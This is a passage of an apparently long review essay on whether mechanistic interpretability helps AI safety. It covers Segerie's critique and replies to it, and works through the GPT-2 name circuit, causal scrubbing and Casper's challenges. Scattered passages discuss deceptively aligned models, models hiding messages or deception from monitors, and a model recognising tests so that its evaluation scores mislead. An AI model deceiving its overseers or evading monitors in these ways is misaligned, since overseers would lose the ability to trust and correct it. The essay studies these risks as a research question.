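Segerie thought researchers had no clear idea of what they were trying to produce. If they fully reverse-engineered GPT-4, they might get an annotated computer program that did everything GPT-4 does. He thought this would be too dangerous, because it would make the system much easier to optimise and might let it improve itself. They might instead write an explanation in ordinary language, but it was unclear to him whether this would cover each token, sentence or paragraph. Or they might map the model's functions and find that it can write code and hack, but testers could learn this by asking the model to do those things.

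The best existing explanations did not encourage him. He estimated that explaining the circuit Kevin Wang's team had found in GPT-2 small, along with their methods, would take a three-hour video. The circuit covers the choice of a single token, and explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it considers those two names. Redwood's researchers had tried to explain induction heads in a two-layer model. After refining their hypothesis four times, they recovered 86 per cent of the loss, a measure of how much of the model's performance the hypothesis accounts for. They did not expect to find a hypothesis that people could fully understand.

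Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, estimated in a comment on the post that a good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages, which people would have to be able to query. He thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed on something like this scale to be useful, and that it was very far from doing so.

Segerie was more hopeful about redirecting a model's internal search. A capable model may choose its actions by searching for ways to reach a goal. If researchers could find where the model represents that goal, they could replace it with a better one without understanding the rest of the model. He thought recent work on a network that solves mazes was a promising start.

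Segerie was less sure about steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Segerie wondered whether this was much more than a new way of prompting. He pointed out that if a model is deceptive on both a joyful prompt and a sad one, adding the difference just makes it joyful and deceptive. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher considering related work, commented that Segerie had barely criticised the idea.

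Microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned without letting it act, seemed much less promising to Segerie. Companies have strong economic reasons to build agents, and people had learned very little about the world by examining networks. Go players, for example, learned from Go programs by watching them play. He also cited a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that had found no new chess ideas inside it. The study was weak evidence, though, because its researchers had looked only for concepts that another chess program already used.

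Segerie also made an argument in principle, which he admitted was fuzzy. Nobody needs to extract a fact from a model if it is already on the internet. Discovering a new fact usually requires experiments or active reasoning, and a system that does either is an agent. A model might pick up a deep pattern in its training data that nobody had written down, but Segerie thought a model that could do this without exploring would be more capable than a legendary mathematician, and so probably too dangerous.

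This seems wrong for narrow systems, which can be far better than people at one thing and otherwise harmless. Researchers later extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to strong chess players. Segerie called their paper very cool and amended his view a little. He still thought the work was closer to a detailed study of behaviour than to a microscope, because AlphaZero is an agent. He also expected future general-purpose systems to teach people such concepts directly.

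### Where newcomers were going

The best use Segerie could find for interpretability was outreach. His students enjoyed it, and it gave him striking results to show them, such as tokens that made GPT models behave bizarrely and a model trained on moves from the game Othello that had learned to represent the board. But he already had enough material for ten hours of classes, and he thought most of the people interpretability attracted should then work on something else.

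Segerie cited figures to show how attractive interpretability was. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical work in AI safety, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Competition for interpretability places on the research programme SERI MATS was so strong, according to Segerie, that some people lost motivation after being rejected.

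The person who had run that round of ARENA objected in the comments that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and did not have to be about safety. Participants had chosen interpretability partly because they had spent a lot of time around people who worked on it. In their feedback, some had become keener on mechanistic interpretability and others less keen, but they were more consistently positive about technical safety research as a whole. The organiser had personally been choosing between interpretability and a career in finance. The organiser accepted that the course might have focused too much on interpretability.

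Segerie's figures measure how popular interpretability was, but any harm from that popularity depends on what the people who chose it would otherwise have done. Interpretability added people to safety work if they would have gone into finance, but it may have drawn them away from more useful work if they would have tested models for dangerous abilities. Neither the project count nor the organiser's account shows which was more common. Richard Ngo, who strongly disagreed with the post, still thought newcomers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

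Nanda's longlist included the rhetorical question of when understanding these systems would not be helpful. Segerie answered that it might not help when money and people are scarce. He was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability, but he singled out the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He told Rohin Shah that people outside the big companies could do interpretability because it needed little computing power or prestige. DeepMind could then use its reputation to publish papers that would help governments and companies coordinate.

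### False assurance

Segerie also suspected that interpretability made people feel safer than they were. He remembered spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and then overestimating how much he understood. Many researchers had similarly trusted methods that highlight the important parts of an image, until tests showed that most of them were misleading.

He also accused the field of contributing to safety-washing, in which companies could use safety research to make their work on more powerful AI look legitimate. He based this mostly on impression, and acknowledged that the problem was not unique to interpretability. There is better evidence that outsiders drew false comfort from the research. Casper later wrote that Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders had led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved and models would therefore be safe. It also seemed to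 have led to a policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates because interpretability had supposedly been solved.

Segerie thought that solving interpretability would still leave people in danger. Physicists understand nuclear weapons very well, but the weapons can still kill millions of people. At least half of the risks on one list he consulted did not directly involve deception or interpretability. He wrote that perhaps his main problem with the field was that it encouraged people to think they had to build dangerous AI and then make it safe, when he would rather they didn't build it.

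### What he wanted instead

Segerie hoped to keep AI systems in a form that people could supervise without examining their activations. He expected the first models of roughly human ability to work through complicated plans in written English, which would be much easier to monitor. Fabien Roger, who had set out the conditions for this, gave them a 20 per cent chance of holding. Segerie put the chance at about 60 per cent and wanted to raise it through regulation and technical work, such as training models to reason one step at a time and preventing them from hiding messages in ordinary text.

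He also liked cognitive emulation, a proposal to reproduce the abilities of a large model with several smaller ones that send one another messages in plain English. If the combined system had deceptive thoughts, people might see them in the messages. But he expected it to be extremely hard to engineer and thought nobody would ever use it.

Most of his other suggestions concerned governance and public understanding. They included benchmarks for dangerous abilities, demonstrations of what existing models could do, and technical research to support regulation. He wanted to slow AI down by spreading a culture of safety, wait a couple of decades, and then reconsider.

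The alternatives did not face the same scrutiny as interpretability, and Segerie admitted in the post that he would not argue much for them. His favourite technical approach was adversarial training, including a version that disturbs a model's internal activations, but he called his own example of the standard version more of a negative result. Redwood had trained a classifier to catch descriptions of injuries and reduced the share it missed on ordinary examples from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent. People using Redwood's tools could still find an example that fooled it in 26 minutes on average, up from 13 before.

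Shah pointed out that some of the complaints about interpretability apply to any method for building aligned models, and suggested that Segerie should have written a post against almost every theory of impact of alignment. Segerie replied that he did think most alignment work mattered less than governance, and that he had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. The post is therefore less damaging to interpretability than it looks. Someone who expects people to build very capable AI soon, whatever anyone says, has to compare interpretability with other technical research, and the post is much less useful for that comparison.

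### How Segerie graded himself

Segerie reviewed the post around the end of 2024 and gave each main claim a rough probability of having been right. He was still happy to have written it, but had become more optimistic about interpretability. The success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him, because friends had tried the idea and it hadn't seemed to work. He guessed that computing power had made the difference, which fits badly with what he had told Shah. He now thought enumerative safety might be a possible goal after all, and that he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features.

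Segerie was still not confident that autoencoders would work. He said that one set captured only 65 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, so a model rebuilt from them would be much worse than the original. Developers had not applied the method to their largest models because of the cost. An autoencoder trained on text that never triggers a hidden behaviour might also have no feature for that behaviour. Segerie still thought it was a mistake to ask whether a feature is dangerous, since a model can have a feature for lies without telling any.

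Representation engineering also changed his mind. In this approach, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. He admitted that he had been overconfident in treating steering as another form of prompting. He thought he had given too little credit to the scientific value of understanding models, and had been basically wrong to fear that useful results would be too dangerous to publish.

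He was more than 90 per cent sure that he had been right about prediction, because he knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably forecast future systems. He was between 30 and 70 per cent sure of his general claim that other methods work better. He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task outside toy models, although he mentioned one company that claimed to have done so with sparse autoencoders.

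Segerie was grading his own work, and he had seldom specified in the original post what would count as being wrong, so these grades are not an independent test. The points on which he changed his mind are more informative than those on which he stood by his view, because he had no obvious reason to concede more than he had to. His priorities had hardly changed. He had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the kind of work he had recommended, and he thought that companies' safety policies and tests of dangerous abilities had reduced risk much more than interpretability had.

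### The case against mechanisms in 2025

The post had advised readers to ask what Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, would do. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) later argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers were studying models at the wrong scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Large AI models are also complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, so explaining them part by part may be just as futile. Models often behave much the same after someone removes whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott took as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

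They also argued that a useful explanation would have to be impossibly short. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, there would be little need for such a large model. A shorter explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

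As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott listed five lines of work that they thought had disappointed. The first was generating images that excite neurons, and the second was mapping the important parts of an input. In one test, such maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random numbers, so the maps could not have shown much of what the model had learned. The third was a study of the language model BERT in which a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried different text. The last two were DeepMind's attempt to explain a circuit in its large model Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent".

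They first said that DeepMind had made mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but later described a retreat from sparse autoencoders, which are only one of the field's methods. They also had an alternative to promote, representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. They credited it with making models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

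Their argument about length is strongest against anyone who expects to understand a model by reading a short summary. No one was ever supposed to hold all of Greenblatt's 200,000 pages in their head. Engineers can't do that with an aircraft's full design either, but they can look up the part they need. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it also counts against representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty describes a model far more briefly than a collection of circuits does and presumably leaves out even more exceptions.

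Potts considered a milder form of this scepticism, in which researchers concentrate on improving models and leave deeper theories for later. He allowed that it might justify caution about investing too much in interpretability, but said that if he held that view, he would hope someone else was willing to do the opposite. Hendrycks and Hiscott did not ask researchers to stop mechanistic work, though they wanted it to receive less money and attention, and wanted anyone planning for AI safety to assume that it would fail.

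## The view that understanding should come before usefulness

Segerie started from the outcomes people wanted and asked how interpretability would produce them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought this was the wrong way to judge new science. In the highest-rated comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he argued that people can rarely imagine the uses of a breakthrough before it happens. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits.

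Ngo called Segerie's approach backchaining. He wanted more forward-chaining, in which researchers look for questions that give them useful feedback and a better understanding of the world, and then see where the answers lead. He thought alignment researchers did too much backchaining and most machine-learning researchers did too little. He also thought interpretability was clearly the most promising route to a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and that this was reason enough to do it. Segerie hoped for AI that was safe by design, but Ngo replied that designers would first have to understand what happens inside the networks.

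### What makes research promising

Segerie objected that this "proves too much", because the same argument could justify almost any research. He saw no way to choose between research directions without examining the difficulties of each.

Ngo said that promising research has deep problems and fascinating phenomena, and ideally gives researchers rapid feedback from reality. He thought interpretability had all of this, and that if Segerie wanted something more specific, that standard would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past.

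This is a fair answer to Segerie's charge, because much research would fail Ngo's test. But Ngo took his examples from research that succeeded. Another commenter compared the search for ways to keep advanced AI safe to medieval attempts at perpetual motion. Those inventors also had a deep problem and rapid feedback, since their machines kept stopping. People still went on trying until physicists had a theory that ruled the machines out.

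Another objection was that there are many kinds of understanding, and safety may need a particular one. A commenter compared the problem to making more superconductors. One could try to work out why they superconduct, but that might fail, and even with a good theory, designing a material that is cheap to produce is a separate problem that could take decades. People also find new superconductors by trial and measurement. The commenter argued that someone could likewise explain a network's mechanisms and still not know how to design a safe one.

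Another commenter objected that most of the leading interpretability research seemed unlikely to help with safety any time soon. Ngo answered that much of Segerie's post took the form "I don't see how", and that nobody sees how to do something until somebody invents a technique for it. This is true, but it doesn't show that anyone will invent the technique. The commenter replied that people had been making similar claims for interpretability for more than seven years, with too few successes to justify the effort.

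If Ngo is right, interpretability should produce general principles about deep learning, or kinds of tool that nobody had thought to put on a list like Nanda's. He would be wrong if it produced only more descriptions of individual circuits. He didn't say when to expect these results, which matters to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Segerie wanted to deal first with misuse and grossly negligent accidents, and said he would gladly put resources back into alignment once people could avoid those. Ngo thought most research on coordination was shallow, because it helps people act now without helping them work out how to do better later.

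Ngo's argument also doesn't show how many people should work on interpretability. It would justify a field of 20 researchers or 2,000 equally well, and he thought that newcomers were doing too much of it.

### Whether theory is a shorter route

A commenter called interstice shared Ngo's goal but thought that anyone who wanted a principled understanding of deep learning should work on the theory directly. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, interstice gave the example of the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks. It treats the network's output as changing in a straight line as the weights move away from their random starting values:

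f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here x is the input, θ₀ is the set of starting weights, θ is the set of trained weights, and ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. Because ∇f is fixed at the start, training can only change how the network combines features it already had by chance. This restriction makes the mathematics tractable. If such a theory explained 80 per cent of a model's behaviour, interstice suggested, researchers could use interpretability to find out what caused the other 20 per cent.

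Ngo didn't think this was any more direct. He thought a grand theory would have to connect networks to the structure of the real world, and he doubted that the kernel would help much with that. He pointed out that statistical learning theory, an older body of mathematics about when learned rules generalise, had misled people about whether deep networks would succeed. He had more hope for theoretical work like a paper by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, which tied the success of networks to properties of the world such as symmetry.

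Another participant, Zach, cited the model that had learned to represent the Othello board. Interpretability researchers had changed that representation to check that the model uses it. Most theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect the model to learn such a representation. Interstice explained that it is especially surprising under the kernel theory, because neurons that detect board states would be extremely rare in a random network, and the theory assumes that training does not create them.

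interstice agreed that the kernel could only be a provisional theory. Nobody had used it to explain why language models can do one real task and not another, although interstice thought the same was true of other theories and of most interpretability work. It might still be useful as a comparison. Kernel methods are often only a few percentage points less accurate than real networks, so the examples they get wrong may be the ones that depend on learned features.

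The Othello result supports Ngo, since researchers found it by looking inside a model and theorists had not predicted it. But it also supports interstice's view of how the two kinds of work fit together, because it surprised only people whose theories had led them to expect something else. Neither Ngo nor interstice showed that their preferred research would lead to a principled understanding sooner.

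### New means for alignment methods

Rohin Shah defended interpretability for a different reason. He liked the idea of a principled understanding of deep learning, but said he wouldn't do basic interpretability research if that were his goal. Speaking for himself, not Google DeepMind, he described its interpretability work as mainly a bet that it would let people designing alignment methods do things they couldn't do before.

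One example was debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against one another in front of a judge. If a tool could reliably report what topics a model was thinking about, each debater could criticise its opponent's hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah was not sure how much this would add to simple cross-examination. Another tool might find the fact on which a model's decision turns. If a model approving loans relied on the applicant's postcode, a tester who knew this could change only the postcode and see whether the decision changed when it shouldn't. Investigators could also use such tools after an AI did something alarming, to tell whether it had been deceptive or had not known a relevant fact.

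Shah counted Redwood's injury classifier as roughly an early case of interpretability helping with adversarial training. The tool that helped people fool the classifier highlighted the words to which the classifier's output was most sensitive, which is a very crude way of looking inside a model. Segerie found this technique underwhelming, but he also reported that people using the tool had been the most useful source of failures.

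Shah's defence is easier to test than Ngo's. If Shah is right, some alignment methods will come to work better with an interpretability component than without it, and researchers can check by taking the component out. He thought it would be very hard to say in advance which affordances would appear. He still wanted researchers to try practical tasks, such as fixing a model's faults, because people who have misunderstood the model will fail at them. He didn't think interpretability had to beat other methods at those tasks yet. Some of his colleagues worried that focusing on tasks would draw people away from fundamental problems such as superposition, and he had some sympathy with that worry.

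The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind later took a similar position, writing that researchers need feedback from good proxy tasks and can have a large effect without near-complete understanding. The team advised starting focused projects with a theory of change, which is closer to Segerie's method than to Ngo's, but left room for exploratory projects in settings likely to be useful. Segerie moved towards Shah in his own review of the post, showing more sympathy for exploratory work because it might offer options that nobody yet knew about.

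This defence depends more than any other on how the field allocates its people and money. If ten researchers spend three years on a tool that makes debate slightly more reliable, that gain has to be compared with what they could have done for debate in the same time without looking inside the model.

### Evaluations and models that recognise them

Segerie had quoted Evan Hubinger on how hard it would be to detect deception with interpretability tools. Hubinger commented that he thought every other way of detecting it was even harder. He also expected people would need interpretability to build good safety evaluations, the tests developers run to see whether a model is dangerous. Evaluations looked likely to become the main tool of AI governance, and Segerie had argued that norms and regulation should rely on them instead of interpretability. If Hubinger was right, Segerie's alternative depended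 on the research he wanted to cut back.

Segerie's other alternative was to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Hubinger was sceptical, because a model need not write down its deception legibly. If it did, and its trainers penalised the model for it, the model might learn to hide the deception better. He hoped interpretability would let trainers select directly for the kinds of thinking they wanted. But that proposal has much the same weakness, because training against an interpretability tool also rewards a model for fooling the tool.

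If Hubinger is right, tests of behaviour alone will sometimes clear a model wrongly, and evaluators will need to look inside the model to find out. There is now some evidence for the first part. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent, a perfect score, on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, so the score was weak evidence of how it would otherwise behave. This does not show that interpretability was the only way to discover the problem.

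The weaker claim, that evidence from internals would make evaluations more convincing, now has unexpected support from a textbook published by CeSIA, the French centre that Segerie co-founded. The textbook notes that the vast majority of evaluations still use behavioural methods. It expresses hope that future ones will combine these with internal evidence, especially when evaluators want to know what a model tends to do and not just what it can do. If internal evidence is only a useful addition, evaluators have to compare its cost with that of more behavioural tests, but some interpretability research is worth paying for even when it is expensive if Hubinger is right that such evidence is necessary.

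### Facts for people who think about deception

Another commenter wanted interpretability to help with conceptual research, which tries to work out in theory how and why AI might go wrong. The commenter's example was that current models were probably not deceptively aligned. People explained this differently, and their explanations led to different plans. Someone who thinks models are safe because of how developers train them will want to keep that training method, while someone who thinks they are merely not capable enough to deceive will expect the safety to disappear as they improve.

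Experiments on behaviour could also help to choose between these explanations. But the commenter suspected that all of them were subtly wrong, in which case an experiment designed to choose between two of them would be misleading. Looking inside a model yields much more information at once, and might suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. The commenter had little hope of finding a "deception neuron" or of fully understanding a model, and so was defending some interpretability work with modest aims.

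This defence of interpretability research depends on the prediction that findings about models' internals will change theorists' views about when deception arises. Segerie replied that past interpretability research had helped him understand deep learning, but that funding was limited and people had to compare the value of an additional hour of it with that of other work.

The commenter answered that researchers cannot simply be moved between problems. Interpretability gives them quick feedback and is easy to enter from ordinary machine learning, while conceptual research often leaves people unsure what problem they are working on. This is a good reason not to assume that every interpretability researcher would otherwise have done conceptual research. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants them to do other experiments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, because those also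 give quick feedback.

### Three general objections, answered in 2025

Dmitry Vaintrob returned to the argument in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025). He thought Segerie's post was largely well argued but disagreed with its conclusion. He summarised the post as three general reasons to doubt interpretability. A blanket critic claims that interpretability will fail to noticeably improve safety in nearly every plausible future, so Vaintrob needed to describe only one reasonably likely future in which it succeeds. He did not consider any of the futures he described more than 50 per cent likely.

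The first objection is that a network could, in principle, contain deception that nobody could ever find. Vaintrob agreed, and thought this was possible even in a model the size of GPT-3. But he argued that training produces a special kind of program, which is unlikely to be as inscrutable as cryptography allows. No method can verify every possible program, yet engineers do verify important pieces of real software. His argument answers the claim that detection is impossible. It is less reassuring about a model that has been under pressure to evade detection, because that pressure could make its computation less ordinary.

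Vaintrob also agreed that nobody was likely to understand a model down to every neuron, and he didn't think anyone should try. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking how its crystals vibrate, because the small-scale details affect the large structure only through a few properties such as heat and strain. If networks separate into scales in the same way, deception would be a large-scale behaviour. Only a couple of such behaviours might be active at each token, so checking every token for deception could take very little computation.

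This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability must explain everything or fail, but it gives up on enumerative safety. It also gives little support to work on circuits in particular. Hendrycks and Hiscott used a similar point about weather and molecules to argue against mechanistic work, and Ryan Greenblatt had already commented on Segerie's post that high-level methods had a clearer path to being useful. Checking each token has another problem, which Hubinger had raised in a passage Segerie quoted. A deceptively aligned model need not think about deception until it has an opportunity to act, just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for the jungle.

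Vaintrob sympathised most with the objection that progress is too slow. He thought it very likely that strange and powerful AI would arrive before researchers had even messy, speculative ways of tracking deception from a model's internals. Nevertheless, he was more hopeful than most sceptics. He compared the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters had many new ways to probe matter but did not know which of their findings were fundamental.

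Vaintrob gave, as one example of progress, a way of measuring the complexity of the algorithm a network has learned, which he called pretty robust. A reader objected that the best evidence from large models came only from simplified networks without non-linear steps. Vaintrob replied that in his own work on modular addition, where the algorithm is known, the measurement matched its complexity well. Casper would have objected that this was a small model doing a task people already understood. Vaintrob also admitted that the field's methods for finding features and circuits might turn out to be irrelevant. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field's techniques on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers later gave up hope of a single true technique and started over, after which the field began to feel exciting again.

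His reply about time is the weakest of the three, because he accepts that the sceptics are probably right and argues only that they might be wrong. That is enough by his own standard, since he concluded only that some fundamental interpretability research is needed, and said he had not shown that it mattered more than coordination, politics or ordinary testing. But Segerie had never called for the research to stop. He wrote that there should probably be more than zero people doing it, and complained, among other things, that too many junior researchers were choosing it over other technical work.

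## Did the methods work beyond small models and hand-picked tasks?

In 2023, Casper and Segerie complained that researchers had explained only small networks doing convenient tasks. The best counterexample at the time was a circuit in GPT-2 small, a real language model but already an old and weak one. The disagreement over scale began with how much that circuit explained.

### The circuit that chooses "Mary"

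In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name by an average of 3.56, a gap called the logit difference, and was the higher of the two 99.3 per cent of the time.

The team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one attention head's contribution with what the same head produced for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been carrying information about the answer. They then looked for the heads that fed into that one, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups, and three steps do most of the work:

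1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads read that record and turn the next group's attention away from John.
3. The last group, the name movers, attends mostly to Mary and copies her name to the output.

To test this account, the team replaced the activations of every attention head outside the circuit with averages that carried no information about the names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. But the team had left the model's blocks of ordinary neurons intact, and when they disabled all of these blocks except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87 per cent therefore covers only how attention heads move information about names, and was measured with the rest of the model still contributing.

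Closeness to the full model's performance is also a weak test of a circuit. A simpler circuit with fewer heads came even closer, although it left out parts that the model uses. When the team disabled all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads performed their function instead.

So the team ran a harder test, disabling the same heads in both the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the team chose heads at random or removed a whole group. But when the team searched for the worst combinations, it found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Other researchers have since found the same kind of self-repair in several larger models, so disabling a part to see what it does can be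 misleading there too.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict which inputs would mislead the model. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of John instead caused no similar increase. They admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that affected the output did not attend to the names.

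### What causal scrubbing tests

Researchers had judged explanations with whatever test suited each paper. In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general test. A researcher first states which parts of a network matter and what each represents. The test then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Someone proposes that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component C is irrelevant. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), a tester can replace A's activation with the one it had for (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are greater than 3, and can replace C's activation with one from any input. If the explanation is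 right, neither swap should change the network's answer. Causal scrubbing makes every permitted swap at once, back to the input, and measures how much worse the network performs.

Researchers usually set a component to zero or to its average instead of replacing its activation with one from another input. Redwood Research argued that the usual method turns the network into a slightly different one, because later parts may depend on the component's normal range of values. An activation from another input keeps that range and removes only the connection with the current input.

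The result is a percentage of loss recovered:

recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

An explanation scores 100 per cent if scrubbing leaves the network's performance unchanged and 0 per cent if the scrubbed network only matches the baseline. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 100, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

### Induction heads turn out to be complicated

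Redwood tried causal scrubbing on a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* covers only text ending in tokens for which induction was likely to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the team fed the induction heads unrelated text, and the team used that higher loss as the baseline.

An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, then copies values from the positions where the two match. On the standard account of induction, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on a head that looks one token back. Scrubbing according to this account recovered 35 per cent, which means that the loss was still about 0.194. The team then refined the account four times, with these results:

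| Explanation | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that exemption with a simple rule for three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

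The team preferred the last version to the one that scored 91 per cent because its claims were more specific. The score alone can mislead, because a less specific explanation permits fewer swaps and so tends to score higher. An explanation consisting only of the claim that everything matters would score 100 per cent.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a bad explanation. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation that ignores heads working against the right answer can appear to account for more of the model's performance than it does. Segerie added in a footnote to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the method checks where a computation happens, not whether a person can understand it.

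Even so, the results were poor for what had been the field's best-understood mechanism in language models. Variengien, who had helped to find the GPT-2 circuit, also applied causal scrubbing to it. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later called the results mediocre. He wrote that causal scrubbing's main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. He thought few people had taken up the method because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad. Another commenter pointed out that it had confirmed the account of modular addition quite well, though that account was of another toy model.

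### How a high percentage can flatter an explanation

A member of the Redwood team later regretted thinking he knew what the percentages meant. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the method, objected that they make an explanation look better than it is, and that it is better to compare the explanation with a smaller model that has the same loss.

In an invented example, a large language model has a loss of 2, a much smaller and less capable one has a loss of 3, and the baseline is 10. If scrubbing raises the large model's loss to 3, the explanation has recovered (10 − 3) ÷ (10 − 2), or 87.5 per cent. Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from easy things, such as common words and basic grammar, that any language model learns. The scrubbed model now predicts text only as well as the small one, so whatever made the large model worth worrying about may be in the remaining 12.5 per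 cent.

The same thing happens with real figures. With Cunningham's autoencoder, Pythia-70M's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it rose from 3.22 to 3.69. Measured against uniform guessing among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, about 94 per cent of the loss is recovered, which hides most of the damage.

The result was worse in Redwood's own study of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The most detailed explanation recovered 72 per cent of the loss, leaving a loss of 1.22. A program that always gave a 26 per cent chance that the brackets balanced would have had a lower loss, 0.573. The team thought the explanation was still meaningful, because the original model was so confident that scrambling its activations was bound to raise the loss a lot. That is a reasonable defence of the explanation, but it doesn't justify using the percentage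 to measure how good the explanation is.

In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt listed ways the work might help without explaining 99 per cent of a model's performance. A commenter guessed that most researchers were already counting on something like this. The objection that the methods explain too little is most serious for the more ambitious aim of ruling out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

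### Two challenges that the solvers did not choose

The tasks in all these studies suited the researchers. Casper meant his two challenges of February 2023 to remove that advantage. He trained two networks on secret rules and asked people to recover the rules and explain the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both as a team, with reservations about the second. They spent about 24 working hours on the basic solution to each, and Heimersheim spent a couple more days on tests and writing up.

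The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two unnamed classes. Casper had given one label to pictures very similar to or very different from a particular numeral 1, and the other label to everything in between. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) plotted the activations of a layer of 200 neurons along their two main directions. The points formed a V, with one class along the arms and the other at the corner. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that detected shapes like the 1, 31 that detected its photographic negative, and 121 that did nothing. The rule they inferred matched 96.2 per cent of the network's labels, and 93 to 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same under causal scrubbing.

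They also ran into the problem Redwood had described with setting activations to zero. The neurons for the negative image normally had activations below zero, so zeroing them effectively switched them on, and the model put nearly every picture into one class.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Casper's rule for the labels combined inequalities, powers and remainders, and the network got 98.6 per cent of the pairs right. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's second write-up shows that the attention mechanism hardly mattered. The two numbers contributed to two scores, and the network gave one label if both scores passed a threshold and the other label if not. When they tested this account by scrubbing, 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same. But they could not recover Casper's rule, and argued that nobody could, because the network had never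 learned it. The network had memorised the shapes that the labels made on a grid and filled in the gaps.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called the first solution a clear win but had reservations about the second. He had expected both challenges to remain unsolved for longer, and several other people who tried them had got stuck. But he thought the second result undermined the idea that networks secretly contain neat programs like the one for modular addition. If networks often just interpolate between remembered examples, researchers who look for programs will be disappointed. He therefore expected attempts to thoroughly explain realistic models, on tasks that had not been cherry-picked, to make very limited progress and scale poorly.

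The solvers rightly did not see the missing rule as a failure, since they had wanted to know what the network did and had mostly found out. The challenges are decent evidence that the methods could work on tasks somebody else had chosen, but they are no evidence about whether the methods would work on larger models. Casper acknowledged this himself when he called both challenges completely toy.

### Chinchilla and the neurons of GPT-2 XL

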